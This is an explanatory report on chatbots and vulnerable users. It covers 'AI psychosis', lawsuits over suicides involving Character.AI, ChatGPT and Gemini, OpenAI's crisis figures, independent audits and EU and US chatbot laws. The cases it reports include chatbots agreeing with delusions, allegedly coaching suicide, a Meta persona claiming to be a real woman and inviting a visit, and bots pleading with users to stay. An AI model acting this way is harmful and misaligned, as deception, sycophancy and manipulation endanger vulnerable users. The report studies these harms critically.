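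Other features of the test could make models look worse. A new model has to continue a conversation that another chatbot has already led astray, and it might never have reached that point itself. Also, not every reply in an excerpt about self-harm needs to discourage it. The judge is another source of error, because its ratings agreed only moderately with human ones, and it was an OpenAI model grading OpenAI's own products.

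The test measures a model's replies, not their effects on readers. Moore and colleagues point out that a low score doesn't show that a model is safe for someone with psychosis. Companies have released newer models since the researchers ran the test.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Journalists and some clinicians call these cases "AI psychosis", which suggests a new illness with a known cause. In their 2025 commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, the psychologists Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson argue that people with psychosis have always worked books, films and new technology into their delusions. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them, in one case through invisible wires connected to the bed. On this view, a man who thinks ChatGPT is a god might have believed a century ago that his radio was sending him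 messages.

The comparison has a weakness, because ChatGPT told Brooks for weeks that he was right, whereas Tausk's patients had to imagine what the machine was doing and a radio never answered a listener's doubts. Carlbring and Andersson partly accept this point, since they too discuss how sycophancy may reinforce psychotic thinking.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison with *folie à deux*. In the classic condition, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone close who isn't psychotic. A chatbot isn't ill, so it can't play the first role, and the user may be ill rather than a healthy person who has picked up a strange idea. Dohnány and colleagues say they make no strong claims about what a chatbot believes. The stronger objection is that nobody knows the diagnosis in most reported cases.

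Illness may also cause heavy chatbot use. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps less, talks more and has grand ideas, and a chatbot is available all night to discuss them. The long conversation would then be an early symptom, although the chatbot could still make the episode worse. Dohnány and colleagues include two clinicians who have seen patients with emerging psychosis and mania use chatbots extensively, but such observations can't show whether the illness or the heavy use came first.

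Different explanations can be true of different people. Brooks fits the idea of a new harm fairly well, because he had no history of illness and recovered when he found contrary evidence. The woman who believed she could reach her brother fits a mixed explanation, in which stimulants and lost sleep made her vulnerable and the chatbot encouraged the delusion.

Large numbers of cases wouldn't settle the question either, because so many people use chatbots. Hannah Jongsma and colleagues (2019) combined studies from many countries and estimated that about 27 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were typical, more than 300,000 of them would develop one each year even if chatbots had no effect. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or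 mania, but for the same reason, this figure doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT made ill.

A rise in first episodes of psychosis among heavy users, compared with similar people who seldom use chatbots, would be better evidence of a new harm. Many of the chat logs in the 19-person study have timestamps and go back more than a year, so researchers could use them to check whether users began writing through the night before or after their beliefs became strange.

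## Suicidal users, court cases and company safeguards

One of the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' log study died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Several American families who lost someone in similar circumstances have sued the companies involved. Chatbots keep records, so these cases come with unusually detailed evidence, but the public has mostly seen only the passages that the families' lawyers chose to quote. (Anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain and Ireland.)

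### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google, which had close business ties to the company. She alleged that they had marketed a dangerous product to children, that its chatbots had drawn her son into an emotional and sexual relationship, and that the app had no adequate response when he mentioned suicide.

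The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including one for wrongful death, but dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage.

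Garcia's lawyers called the decision "truly historic" in Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). But a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the complaint's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy, so Conway did not find that Character.AI had contributed to Sewell's death. No jury will decide that question, because in January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and several other families. Fortune (2026) reports that the filings contained no admission of liability.

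### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court that August. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, that it discouraged him from turning to his family, and that it gave him information that helped him end his life. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that nobody intervened.

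OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its answer that November, it said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. It also said he had broken its terms of use, which require parental consent for minors and forbid users from bypassing safeguards.

Both sides' accounts of the messages could be accurate, because a chatbot could recommend help 100 times and still give a dangerous reply later. The harder dispute is whether OpenAI caused Adam's death. American courts have traditionally held that suicide breaks the causal link between an earlier wrong and a death, although they recognise exceptions. Another old rule, which favours the family, makes someone who wrongs an unusually fragile person responsible for all the resulting harm, even if a sturdier person would have been unhurt. If a court applied that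 rule, Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts might not excuse OpenAI, and could count against it if the company should have noticed them.

A court has coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026). The announcement doesn't list the cases. No court appears to have decided since then whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

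### Gavalas v. Google

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, started using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel planning. He died by suicide on 2 October. His father, Joel, sued Google in March 2026, alleging that Gemini drew Jonathan into a series of delusions and guided him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport (O'Brien, 2026). The suit also alleges that Gemini encouraged him to end his life.

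Google responded that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. In May it asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), Google argues that the complaint is framed around Gemini's design but really objects to what Gemini wrote, and that courts developed product liability law for physical goods rather than ideas.

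The distinction between design and words is hard to apply to a chatbot. The lack of a feature that would end a dangerous conversation is clearly a matter of design, and a single cruel sentence looks like speech. Training a model to be agreeable is also a design choice, but it affects users only through the model's words. Conway's ruling doesn't bind the California federal court hearing the Gavalas case, which appears not to have ruled on Google's motion by early December 2026.

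### Newer suits

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of their claims resemble ones that Meta had recently settled over teenagers' use of social media. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

A second suit against Google concerns a 13-year-old girl. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a summary by her lawyers, says she wasn't looking for a chatbot when Gemini appeared in Google's search page on her school laptop, and that within months she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. The complaint alleges that Gemini told her she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress, and that nobody alerted her parents or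 school.

Lawsuits can't show how often chatbots cause such harm, or whether chatbots prevent more of it than they cause. Families don't sue when a chatbot helps prevent a death. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't rule out that those students would have recovered without Replika, but their accounts should be considered alongside those of the families.

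### A man who set out to meet a chatbot

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey. A stroke years earlier had left him cognitively impaired, and he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. On Facebook Messenger he exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. The chatbot repeatedly assured him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York to visit. His family tried to keep him at home, but he hurried out to catch a train, fell, and died of his injuries three days later.

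Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it let chatbots tell people they were real. According to Reuters, the company's internal rules did not forbid chatbots from making such claims or inviting users to meet in person. Reuters based its account on interviews with the family and the chat transcript, not on findings by a court.

The persona's role in his journey is clearer than a chatbot's role in most of the suicide cases, because he would have had no reason to go to that address without the invitation. He could have fallen on any outing, however. Most adults would have taken the invitation as fiction, and the chat carried a notice that its messages were AI-generated. That notice could protect him only if he understood it and kept it in mind while the character told him the opposite.

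### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of serious distress in their conversations. Platformer put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million at the time. The figures in the last column of the table are projections that apply the same rates to today's 1.2 billion users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users |
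|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

One person can appear in more than one row, so adding the rows doesn't give the total number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also warns that small changes in method could alter the estimates considerably. The company's February 2026 update reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new rates.

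These figures show how many people may need a safe reply but, as with psychosis, not how many of them would have been in crisis without ChatGPT. In a large American government survey, 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan during 2023. If each of them had the plan for five or six weeks and told ChatGPT about it every week, about 0.15% of adults would tell it in an average week, which matches OpenAI's figure. If only a quarter of them told ChatGPT, each would need to have had the plan for about 22 weeks to produce the same figure. OpenAI's rate is therefore compatible with ChatGPT users being more suicidal than other people, less suicidal, or about the same. The rate could also rise just because more people trust ChatGPT enough to tell it.

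News reports have dates, so researchers can study whether coverage causes suicides by comparing the periods before and after a report. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020) combined studies of news coverage and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. People start using chatbots at different times, but a company sometimes changes the default model for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it introduced GPT-5. Comparing crisis line calls or hospital visits before and after such a change would give better evidence of cause than counting worrying messages, although only a large effect would stand out from ordinary variation.

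### OpenAI's tests of its own replies

OpenAI published its estimates together with an update to GPT-5. Its automated tests used more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind, and clinicians separately compared the new model's replies with GPT-4o's.

| Kind of conversation | Acceptable replies, previous GPT-5 | Acceptable replies, updated GPT-5 | Fewer bad replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
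|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. In a technical addendum, OpenAI explains that it built the new tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. The old model was therefore bound to score badly on the two new tests, which produced the two largest gains. The clinicians found a smaller but still substantial improvement. They agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies, so what counts as a good reply is often debatable.

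OpenAI also estimates that bad replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in actual use. It didn't publish the rate before or after, so readers can't work out how many people still get them.

### Outside tests of crisis replies

Outside researchers have mostly tested chatbots with short, prepared messages. In one such study, described by Scienceline, none of the 29 chatbots responded adequately to a user whose suicide risk was rising. When the user wrote "I think I will do it", one chatbot praised their determination. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 initially gave phone numbers for another country.

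Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The chatbots avoided directly answering the most dangerous questions but answered those of intermediate risk inconsistently. According to PsyPost, ChatGPT also kept giving an outdated hotline number.

A chatbot that avoids dangerous answers can still fail a suicidal user who feels dismissed. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo-2-32b, an open model, became less likely to invite further conversation as a user gave more signs of risk, which is the opposite of what clinicians recommend. The researchers suspect that other models do the same, but they tested only this one.

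*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test. A Claude model played users who each had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each user wanted one of six things, such as reassurance, agreement with a harmful belief or help with something risky. The researchers ran every combination three times on each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another Claude model rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

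Among users with a mental disorder, chatbots behaved worst with those who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. They behaved significantly better with a mentally healthy user who wanted the same six things. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, and therefore best, average rating at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. When GPT-5 replaced the Claude models that had played the user and rated the chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rating rose to 1.9, but it still did best. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. All nine models tested are now at least a generation out of date.

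Comparisons with healthy users are rare, and this one is useful because it suggests that vulnerable people get worse replies even when they want the same thing. It doesn't show that the same reply affects them more. Part of the gap may come from what the users propose, since agreeing with a manic person's plan to stop sleeping is harmful in a way that agreeing with a healthy person's plan to work late isn't.

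The phrase "clinically validated" in the title means that clinicians checked the ratings, not that the researchers tracked patients. Across 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, the correlation between a clinician and the model was 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, and the University of Oxford cautions against treating the results as failure rates in ordinary use.

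### Why long conversations are riskier

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but break its rules many messages later. Moore and colleagues later tested GPT-5.4 and found that adding hundreds of earlier messages also made it worse at discouraging self-harm.

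OpenAI says parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, but it doesn't explain exactly why. One likely reason is that models tend to continue in the same style, so after 300 messages of intimate agreement, a model is more likely to keep agreeing than to suddenly refuse. Another is that the meaning of a message can depend on something the user said much earlier. A girl's question about how long her parents will be out seems harmless by itself, but is worrying if she mentioned suicide the night before. A filter that checks one message at a time would miss the connection, and so might a model that no longer has the earlier message.

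The more messages someone sends about suicide, the more likely they are to get an unsafe reply, even if the safeguards don't weaken. Suppose a model replies safely to 99% of such messages, and each failure is independent of the others. Someone who sends one message has a 1% chance of getting an unsafe reply, while someone who sends 100 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one.

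In Weilnhammer and colleagues' test, chatbots behaved worse as conversations went on, and the decline was steepest with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Some of the decline may have come from the simulated users pushing harder. To see whether an early correction helps, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's behaviour improved, and the difference was still detectable five turns later. But the improvement averaged only about 0.4, apparently on the ten-point scale, so correcting a single reply doesn't make the rest of the conversation safe.

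### The safeguards in use

Companies rely most on crisis referral. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to a local helpline, and since September 2025 it has moved some conversations that show acute distress to models that reason before they answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). If the companies' accounts are accurate, Adam Raine and Jonathan Gavalas received many referrals and still died. Court records don't include the people whom referrals helped, so these deaths don't show that referrals are useless. A company could learn more by randomly offering some users a number to dial and others a button that connects them, then counting how many in each group reach a counsellor.

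ChatGPT also suggests a break during very long sessions. Evidence from gambling suggests that such reminders have little effect. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths (2015) studied a pop-up message that appeared after 1,000 slot-machine games in a row on a gambling website. Fewer than 1% of gamblers stopped when they saw a plain version, and 1.4% stopped when it included more personal feedback. Someone who depends on a chatbot for comfort may be just as hard to interrupt.

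Other measures are meant for teenagers. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and parents who use them can receive an alert when their child seems to be in danger. OpenAI also estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document, which means giving up some privacy. Character.AI went further in November 2025 and stopped minors from having open-ended chats with its characters. OpenAI reports "encouraging engagement" with parental controls but gives no figures, and there seem to be no published trials of whether any of these measures reduces self-harm.

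Alerts work best for teenagers with attentive and kind parents. A boy who is afraid of his father may stop telling the chatbot how he feels, or switch to one that doesn't send alerts. For adults, OpenAI planned a "trusted contact" feature, which notifies someone the user has chosen if the user may need support, though lonely users may have nobody to choose. FeedBagel's *OpenAI Data Shows Over 1 Million ChatGPT Users Weekly Discuss Suicide Concerns* indicates that the feature has since launched and is optional.

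All such alerts produce false alarms, because suicidal planning is rare among users as a whole. Suppose 1.2 million of 800 million weekly users are planning suicide, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would send about 1.08 million correct alerts and 0.8 million false ones, so more than four in ten would be wrong. If it wrongly flagged one in 100 of the others, nearly nine in ten alerts would be wrong. A false alarm may only show the user an unnecessary helpline number, but it could also reveal a private conversation to a parent or send police to the user's home. In August 2025 OpenAI said it might report threats against other people to the police but was not reporting self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. The following month Altman announced an exception for minors in imminent danger, saying the company would contact the authorities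 if it couldn't reach the parents.

Slingshot, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, has published some evidence on how well Ash detects high-risk conversations. The company had a language model search 20,000 real conversations, and the model flagged 800 as high-risk, according to MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026). Ash's detector had caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and judged 80 to be high-risk, and Ash had responded appropriately in all but three. Slingshot reports this as a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%.

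That figure overstates how well the detector worked. Even if all 456 conversations it caught were high-risk, it missed 80 of 536, or 15%. Ash responded well in most of the conversations the detector missed, which is a reason to have more than one safeguard. The clinicians rejected 264 of the 344 conversations they read, so about three quarters of the model's additional flags were false alarms. Nobody reports checking the 19,200 conversations that the model didn't flag.

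Independent review could make such figures more trustworthy. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its October update, but the company itself chose the test cases and decided what counted as a good reply. Weilnhammer and colleagues could choose their own test cases, but they tested the models through developer interfaces, without the system prompts, filters and memory that ChatGPT's users get. Reviewers also need to keep writing new tests. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that once companies train their models on a fixed set of prompts, a good score on those prompts no longer shows much about how the models will respond to other messages.

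## Laws that protect vulnerable users of chatbots

Companies adopted most of the safeguards described so far voluntarily, and they may be tempted to weaken them if they lose users to more permissive rivals. Some governments have therefore made protections compulsory. The European Union bans AI systems that manipulate people or exploit certain vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause serious harm. California and New York instead require companies to build specific safety features into companion chatbots, whether or not anyone can prove harm.

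### The European bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits a short list of practices outright. Its first ban, in Article 5(1)(a), covers manipulation. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a regulator must show that:

1. a company marketed, supplied or used an AI system;
2. the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
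3. these techniques were meant to distort someone's behaviour, or did distort it, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decided something they otherwise wouldn't have;
4. this caused someone significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". The regulator must show this exploitation instead of a manipulative technique. It does not have to show an impaired ability to make informed decisions, because such vulnerabilities already reduce that ability. It must still show a material distortion of behaviour and a plausible link to significant harm.

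Neither ban requires intent. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they get better human feedback, which is how Williams and colleagues' models learned to encourage simulated gamblers. But incidental manipulation isn't banned if the company took appropriate precautions. A company that had tested a model for sycophancy before releasing it could cite the test in its defence.

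The requirement of significant harm excludes a lot. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, so the same loss might be significant for a child but not for an adult. Encouraging suicide qualifies, and a companion app could qualify if it makes people so dependent that suicidal behaviour becomes a risk. An app that only uses a human-like manner to keep people engaged does not. Covert political persuasion as weak as what Velez and colleagues found would probably also be legal under this article, because a slight change of opinion about universal basic income is hard to call a significant harm.

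The exploitation ban also leaves out many vulnerable people. It covers children, older people, people with long-term physical or mental impairments, and groups such as refugees and people in extreme poverty. People who are heavily in debt or temporarily unemployed may also be covered. The European Commission expressly excludes loneliness, because anyone can experience it. A lonely 40-year-old with no disability therefore has only the manipulation ban to protect her, and a recently bereaved man is probably in the same position.

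A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone can complain to a regulator, but the Act leaves compensation to other laws. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the EU's AI Office has had sole responsibility since July 2026 for systems whose provider also made the underlying model. These systems should include ChatGPT and Gemini. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the office was due to gain 38 staff to monitor AI companies.

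Both bans have applied since February 2025, but as of early December 2026 no regulator appears to have publicly penalised a chatbot company under either. The EU's first enforcement test concerned incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December. The amendment did not add loneliness or grief to the protected vulnerabilities.

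### Required features in California and New York

In 2025, New York passed the first American law specifically about chatbots. California followed that October with *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243. The two laws have similar aims but differ in detail.

| | California's SB 243 | New York's 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations | Those that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering users, asking about their feelings and discussing personal matters |
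| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | For everyone, at the start and every three hours |
| Crisis protocol | Must prevent suicide and self-harm content and refer users to crisis services | Must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users |
| Extra rules for known minors | Break reminders every three hours, limits on sexual material | None |
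| Public reporting | Protocol online, yearly reports from July 2027 | None |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

It is debatable whether SB 243 covers general-purpose assistants. Its definition seems to fit an assistant that remembers and comforts users, and the law exempts productivity and customer service chatbots only if people use them for nothing else. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that the law could affect chatbots not designed purely for social use. But JCOTS, in its study for Virginia's legislature, cites analysts who worry that the exemptions may let mainstream providers avoid the law.

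The "reasonable person" test in SB 243 is an odd choice for a law about vulnerable users. The law might not require a notice that the chatbot is an AI if only someone as impaired as Thongbue Wongbandue would mistake it for a real person, whereas New York's law would require one every three hours. European regulators can be more flexible because they can consider the average member of a targeted group, or even one individual if the manipulation was personalised.

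SB 243's crisis rule protects adults as well as minors, but it mainly requires a company to maintain a protocol. If a sound protocol failed in one conversation, the company could still argue that it had complied. The law requires break reminders only after three continuous hours, so a teenager who talks with a chatbot for two hours every night might never receive one.

Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is larger, plus legal fees. They must show that the violation caused their injury, which would be difficult for a missing break reminder because few gamblers stopped when they saw a reminder.

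The yearly reports will count crisis referrals and describe the company's protocols, but they won't count dangerous replies. Suppose a company reports 2 million referrals one year and 3 million the next. It may have gained users, become better at detecting crises or referred more people who weren't in crisis. The public couldn't tell whether anyone was safer without the number of users, the number of missed cases and information about what happened afterwards.

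### Other state and federal measures

Legislators in 34 American states introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July, according to JCOTS. Several states modelled their bills on SB 243. Most of the proposals require a crisis protocol and a reminder that the chatbot isn't human, and many forbid chatbots to pose as licensed professionals. Ten of the new laws have special rules for minors, partly because a presidential order discouraging state regulation of AI makes an exception for child safety.

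JCOTS argues that laws should cover every chatbot people use for companionship, whatever the company calls it. It recommends some protections for adults that SB 243 lacks, including break reminders every two hours, a ban on features that make it harder to leave a conversation, and a default model with limited sycophancy. Virginia has not enacted these recommendations.

States have continued to focus on children. California's September 2026 package requires companies to assess the risks their models pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. It also limits the length of chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). In October New York banned a dozen kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot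 behavior with kids*). From 1 January New York's attorney general can sue for damages or ask a court to shut a chatbot down.

JCOTS found that there was no federal chatbot law as of August 2026. The KIDS Act had advanced furthest, passing the House of Representatives. It would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, give minors crisis information, and remind minors to take a break after three hours. The GUARD Act would ban minors from companion chatbots. The SAFE BOTs Act would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health and block state laws on the matters it covers.

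### Three conversations under these laws

No court has ruled on the three conversations below, so the answers follow from the wording of the laws and the Commission's guidelines.

| What the chatbot does | EU exploitation ban | EU manipulation ban | SB 243 and New York's 2025 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers an indebted user to a costly loan | Probably applies if it uses her debts to sell the loan | May apply if it deceives her | No rule about loans |
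| Pleads with a lonely adult to stay | Doesn't apply to loneliness alone | Applies only if serious harm is likely | No ban on pleading |
| Agrees with a paranoid belief | May apply if the user has a lasting mental illness | May apply if the agreement is more than incidental | No crisis duty unless he mentions suicide or self-harm |

The loan is the clearest case for the exploitation ban. The European Commission gives the similar example of a company targeting adverts for predatory loans at desperate people in poor areas. The sales pitches in Jiang and colleagues' tests that cited a customer's lack of money also come close to what the ban describes. It would be harder to accuse an assistant of exploiting debt if it recommended the same lender to everyone.

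The regulator would also have to link the sales pitch to the loan. Suppose 4% of indebted users take the loan after neutral advice and 10% take it after the pitch. If the pitch puts nobody off, it caused six of every ten loans that followed it, although nobody can tell which six. That should be enough for a regulator who has to show only a plausible link. An American user suing over her own loan usually has to show that the pitch more likely than not caused it, and a 60% probability might meet that standard. If the pitch raised the rate to only 6%, it would have caused a third of the loans, and she would probably lose even though the company had harmed many people.

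A chatbot's plea for the user to stay is harder to punish because each plea has little effect. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, pleas delayed people by less than half a minute. A regulator would need evidence that repeated pleas lead to serious dependence, and the trials so far don't provide it. If the user were 15, the exploitation ban could apply, and the Commission mentions chatbots that foster unhealthy attachment in children. But the ban would still apply only if significant harm was likely. JCOTS's proposed rule on leaving conversations would cover the plea whatever the user's age, without proof of harm.

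For the user with the paranoid belief, protection under the exploitation ban would depend largely on his diagnosis. A man with schizophrenia would probably count as disabled, while Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, would not. Under either ban, the regulator would also need to identify something the user did because the chatbot agreed with him, such as stopping his medication, and the company could reply that the agreement was incidental. The two American laws would do little, because a reminder that the chatbot is an AI doesn't contradict a belief that the neighbours are spying on him.

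### Consumer law and advertising rules

Ordinary consumer law fills some of these gaps. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm. Courts usually consider how a practice would affect an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and careful. But they consider the average member of an identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity if the company could foresee that the practice would distort only that group's choices.

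The directive can also prohibit a company from exploiting a misfortune it knows about, if the misfortune is grave enough to impair the customer's judgement. A chatbot that used a man's bereavement to sell him a subscription might therefore break consumer law, even though grief isn't a disability. The directive might also cover the plea to stay, because the Commission's 2021 guidance treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. It usually wouldn't cover a chatbot's agreement with the paranoid belief, since the chatbot isn't selling anything by agreeing.

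American states use similar laws. Levy reports that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October used consumer protection law to accuse it of hurting children and deceiving adults. JCOTS describes two earlier suits about false claims of expertise. Florida alleges that OpenAI led people to think ChatGPT had clinical knowledge it lacks, and Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies over a chatbot that called itself a "Doctor of Psychiatry". A state can often win a deception case by showing that a claim was likely to mislead people, which is easier than proving that a chatbot made someone ill.

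The EU's Digital Services Act also sets rules for large online services. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 because it had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation*). From January OpenAI must publish a searchable record of its adverts, including who paid for them, how they were targeted and how many people they reached. It must also assess and reduce serious risks to users' mental well-being, and this duty isn't limited to children or disabled people.

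ChatGPT's legal designation as a search engine exempts it from two of the Act's bans, which apply only to online platforms. One is on adverts targeted with sensitive personal data, and the other is on manipulative interface design. Constantin reports that OpenAI's system checks whether a conversation is emotionally vulnerable before it places an advert. OpenAI does this to keep adverts out of sensitive moments, but the same check could help an advertiser find distressed people. European data protection law still restricts the use of health data, so this might be illegal.

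### Objections and replies

American critics object that these laws may violate the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive speech as well as to speak. In August, JCOTS considered it too early to say whether anyone would challenge the state laws on this ground. Courts have generally given governments more freedom to require factual notices from businesses than to forbid opinions, so a reminder that a chatbot isn't human should be easier to defend than a ban on agreeing with false beliefs. But notices may also do the least good, since labels on sponsored books barely changed what people chose.

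Rules that protect minors are hard to apply without checking users' ages. SB 243's extra protections apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, which gives it an incentive not to find out. The GUARD Act would remove that incentive by requiring companies to verify the age of everyone who uses a companion chatbot, but an adult who wanted to talk privately about abuse might then have to show an identity document first. As a compromise, JCOTS suggests turning romantic and other intimate features off by default and requiring an account to turn them on. Companies would collect less information this way, but a 14-year-old could still lie about their age.

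A ban could also take support away from people who have no alternative. *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a survey of more than 2,000 pupils aged roughly 11 to 14 by Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina. Two to four children in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. These children might lose the most from the GUARD Act, although they might also be the most likely to become dependent on chatbots.

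SB 243 and New York's 2025 law partly avoid this problem because they let people keep their companions. But a company that fears lawsuits might still train its chatbot to give a hotline number and change the subject whenever someone sounds sad. No published study appears to have measured whether users in either state now get less help.

Lawyers also complain about vague terms such as "reasonable efforts" and "significant harm". The Commission's guidelines give many examples but aren't binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. Most American states have no technical agency that could clarify such terms, and their attorneys general have few staff to spare. But companies can easily satisfy precise rules without helping anyone. A company can send a reminder every three hours and have its chatbot plead with the user in between, whereas a broad ban on harmful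 manipulation could cover tactics that no legislator thought of.

### Recommendations from health experts and psychologists

On 29 January 2026, more than 30 specialists met online for a World Health Organization workshop run by the Delft Digital Ethics Centre. Their first recommendation was to treat generative AI use as a public mental health concern and to address all generative AI products, including those not intended for mental health. This supports JCOTS's case against limiting laws to companion chatbots. The specialists also wanted assessments of AI systems to consider mental health, researchers to track long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence, and developers to design mental health tools with clinicians and people who have experienced mental illness.

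The AI Psychological Research Coalition, which Prinstein helped to found, held its first conference on 19 and 20 October. SmarterArticles reports that participants agreed on seven urgent research topics: mental illness and crises, thinking and learning, relationships, emotions and identity, dependence, the quality of people's information, and child development. They plan to share research infrastructure, coordinate funding and continuously update a review of the evidence.

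Several of the coalition's founding organisations campaign for tighter regulation, and the coalition describes its literature review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". That doesn't make its research agenda wrong, but outside researchers should have access to its data, and it should publish studies that find no harm as readily as those that find harm.

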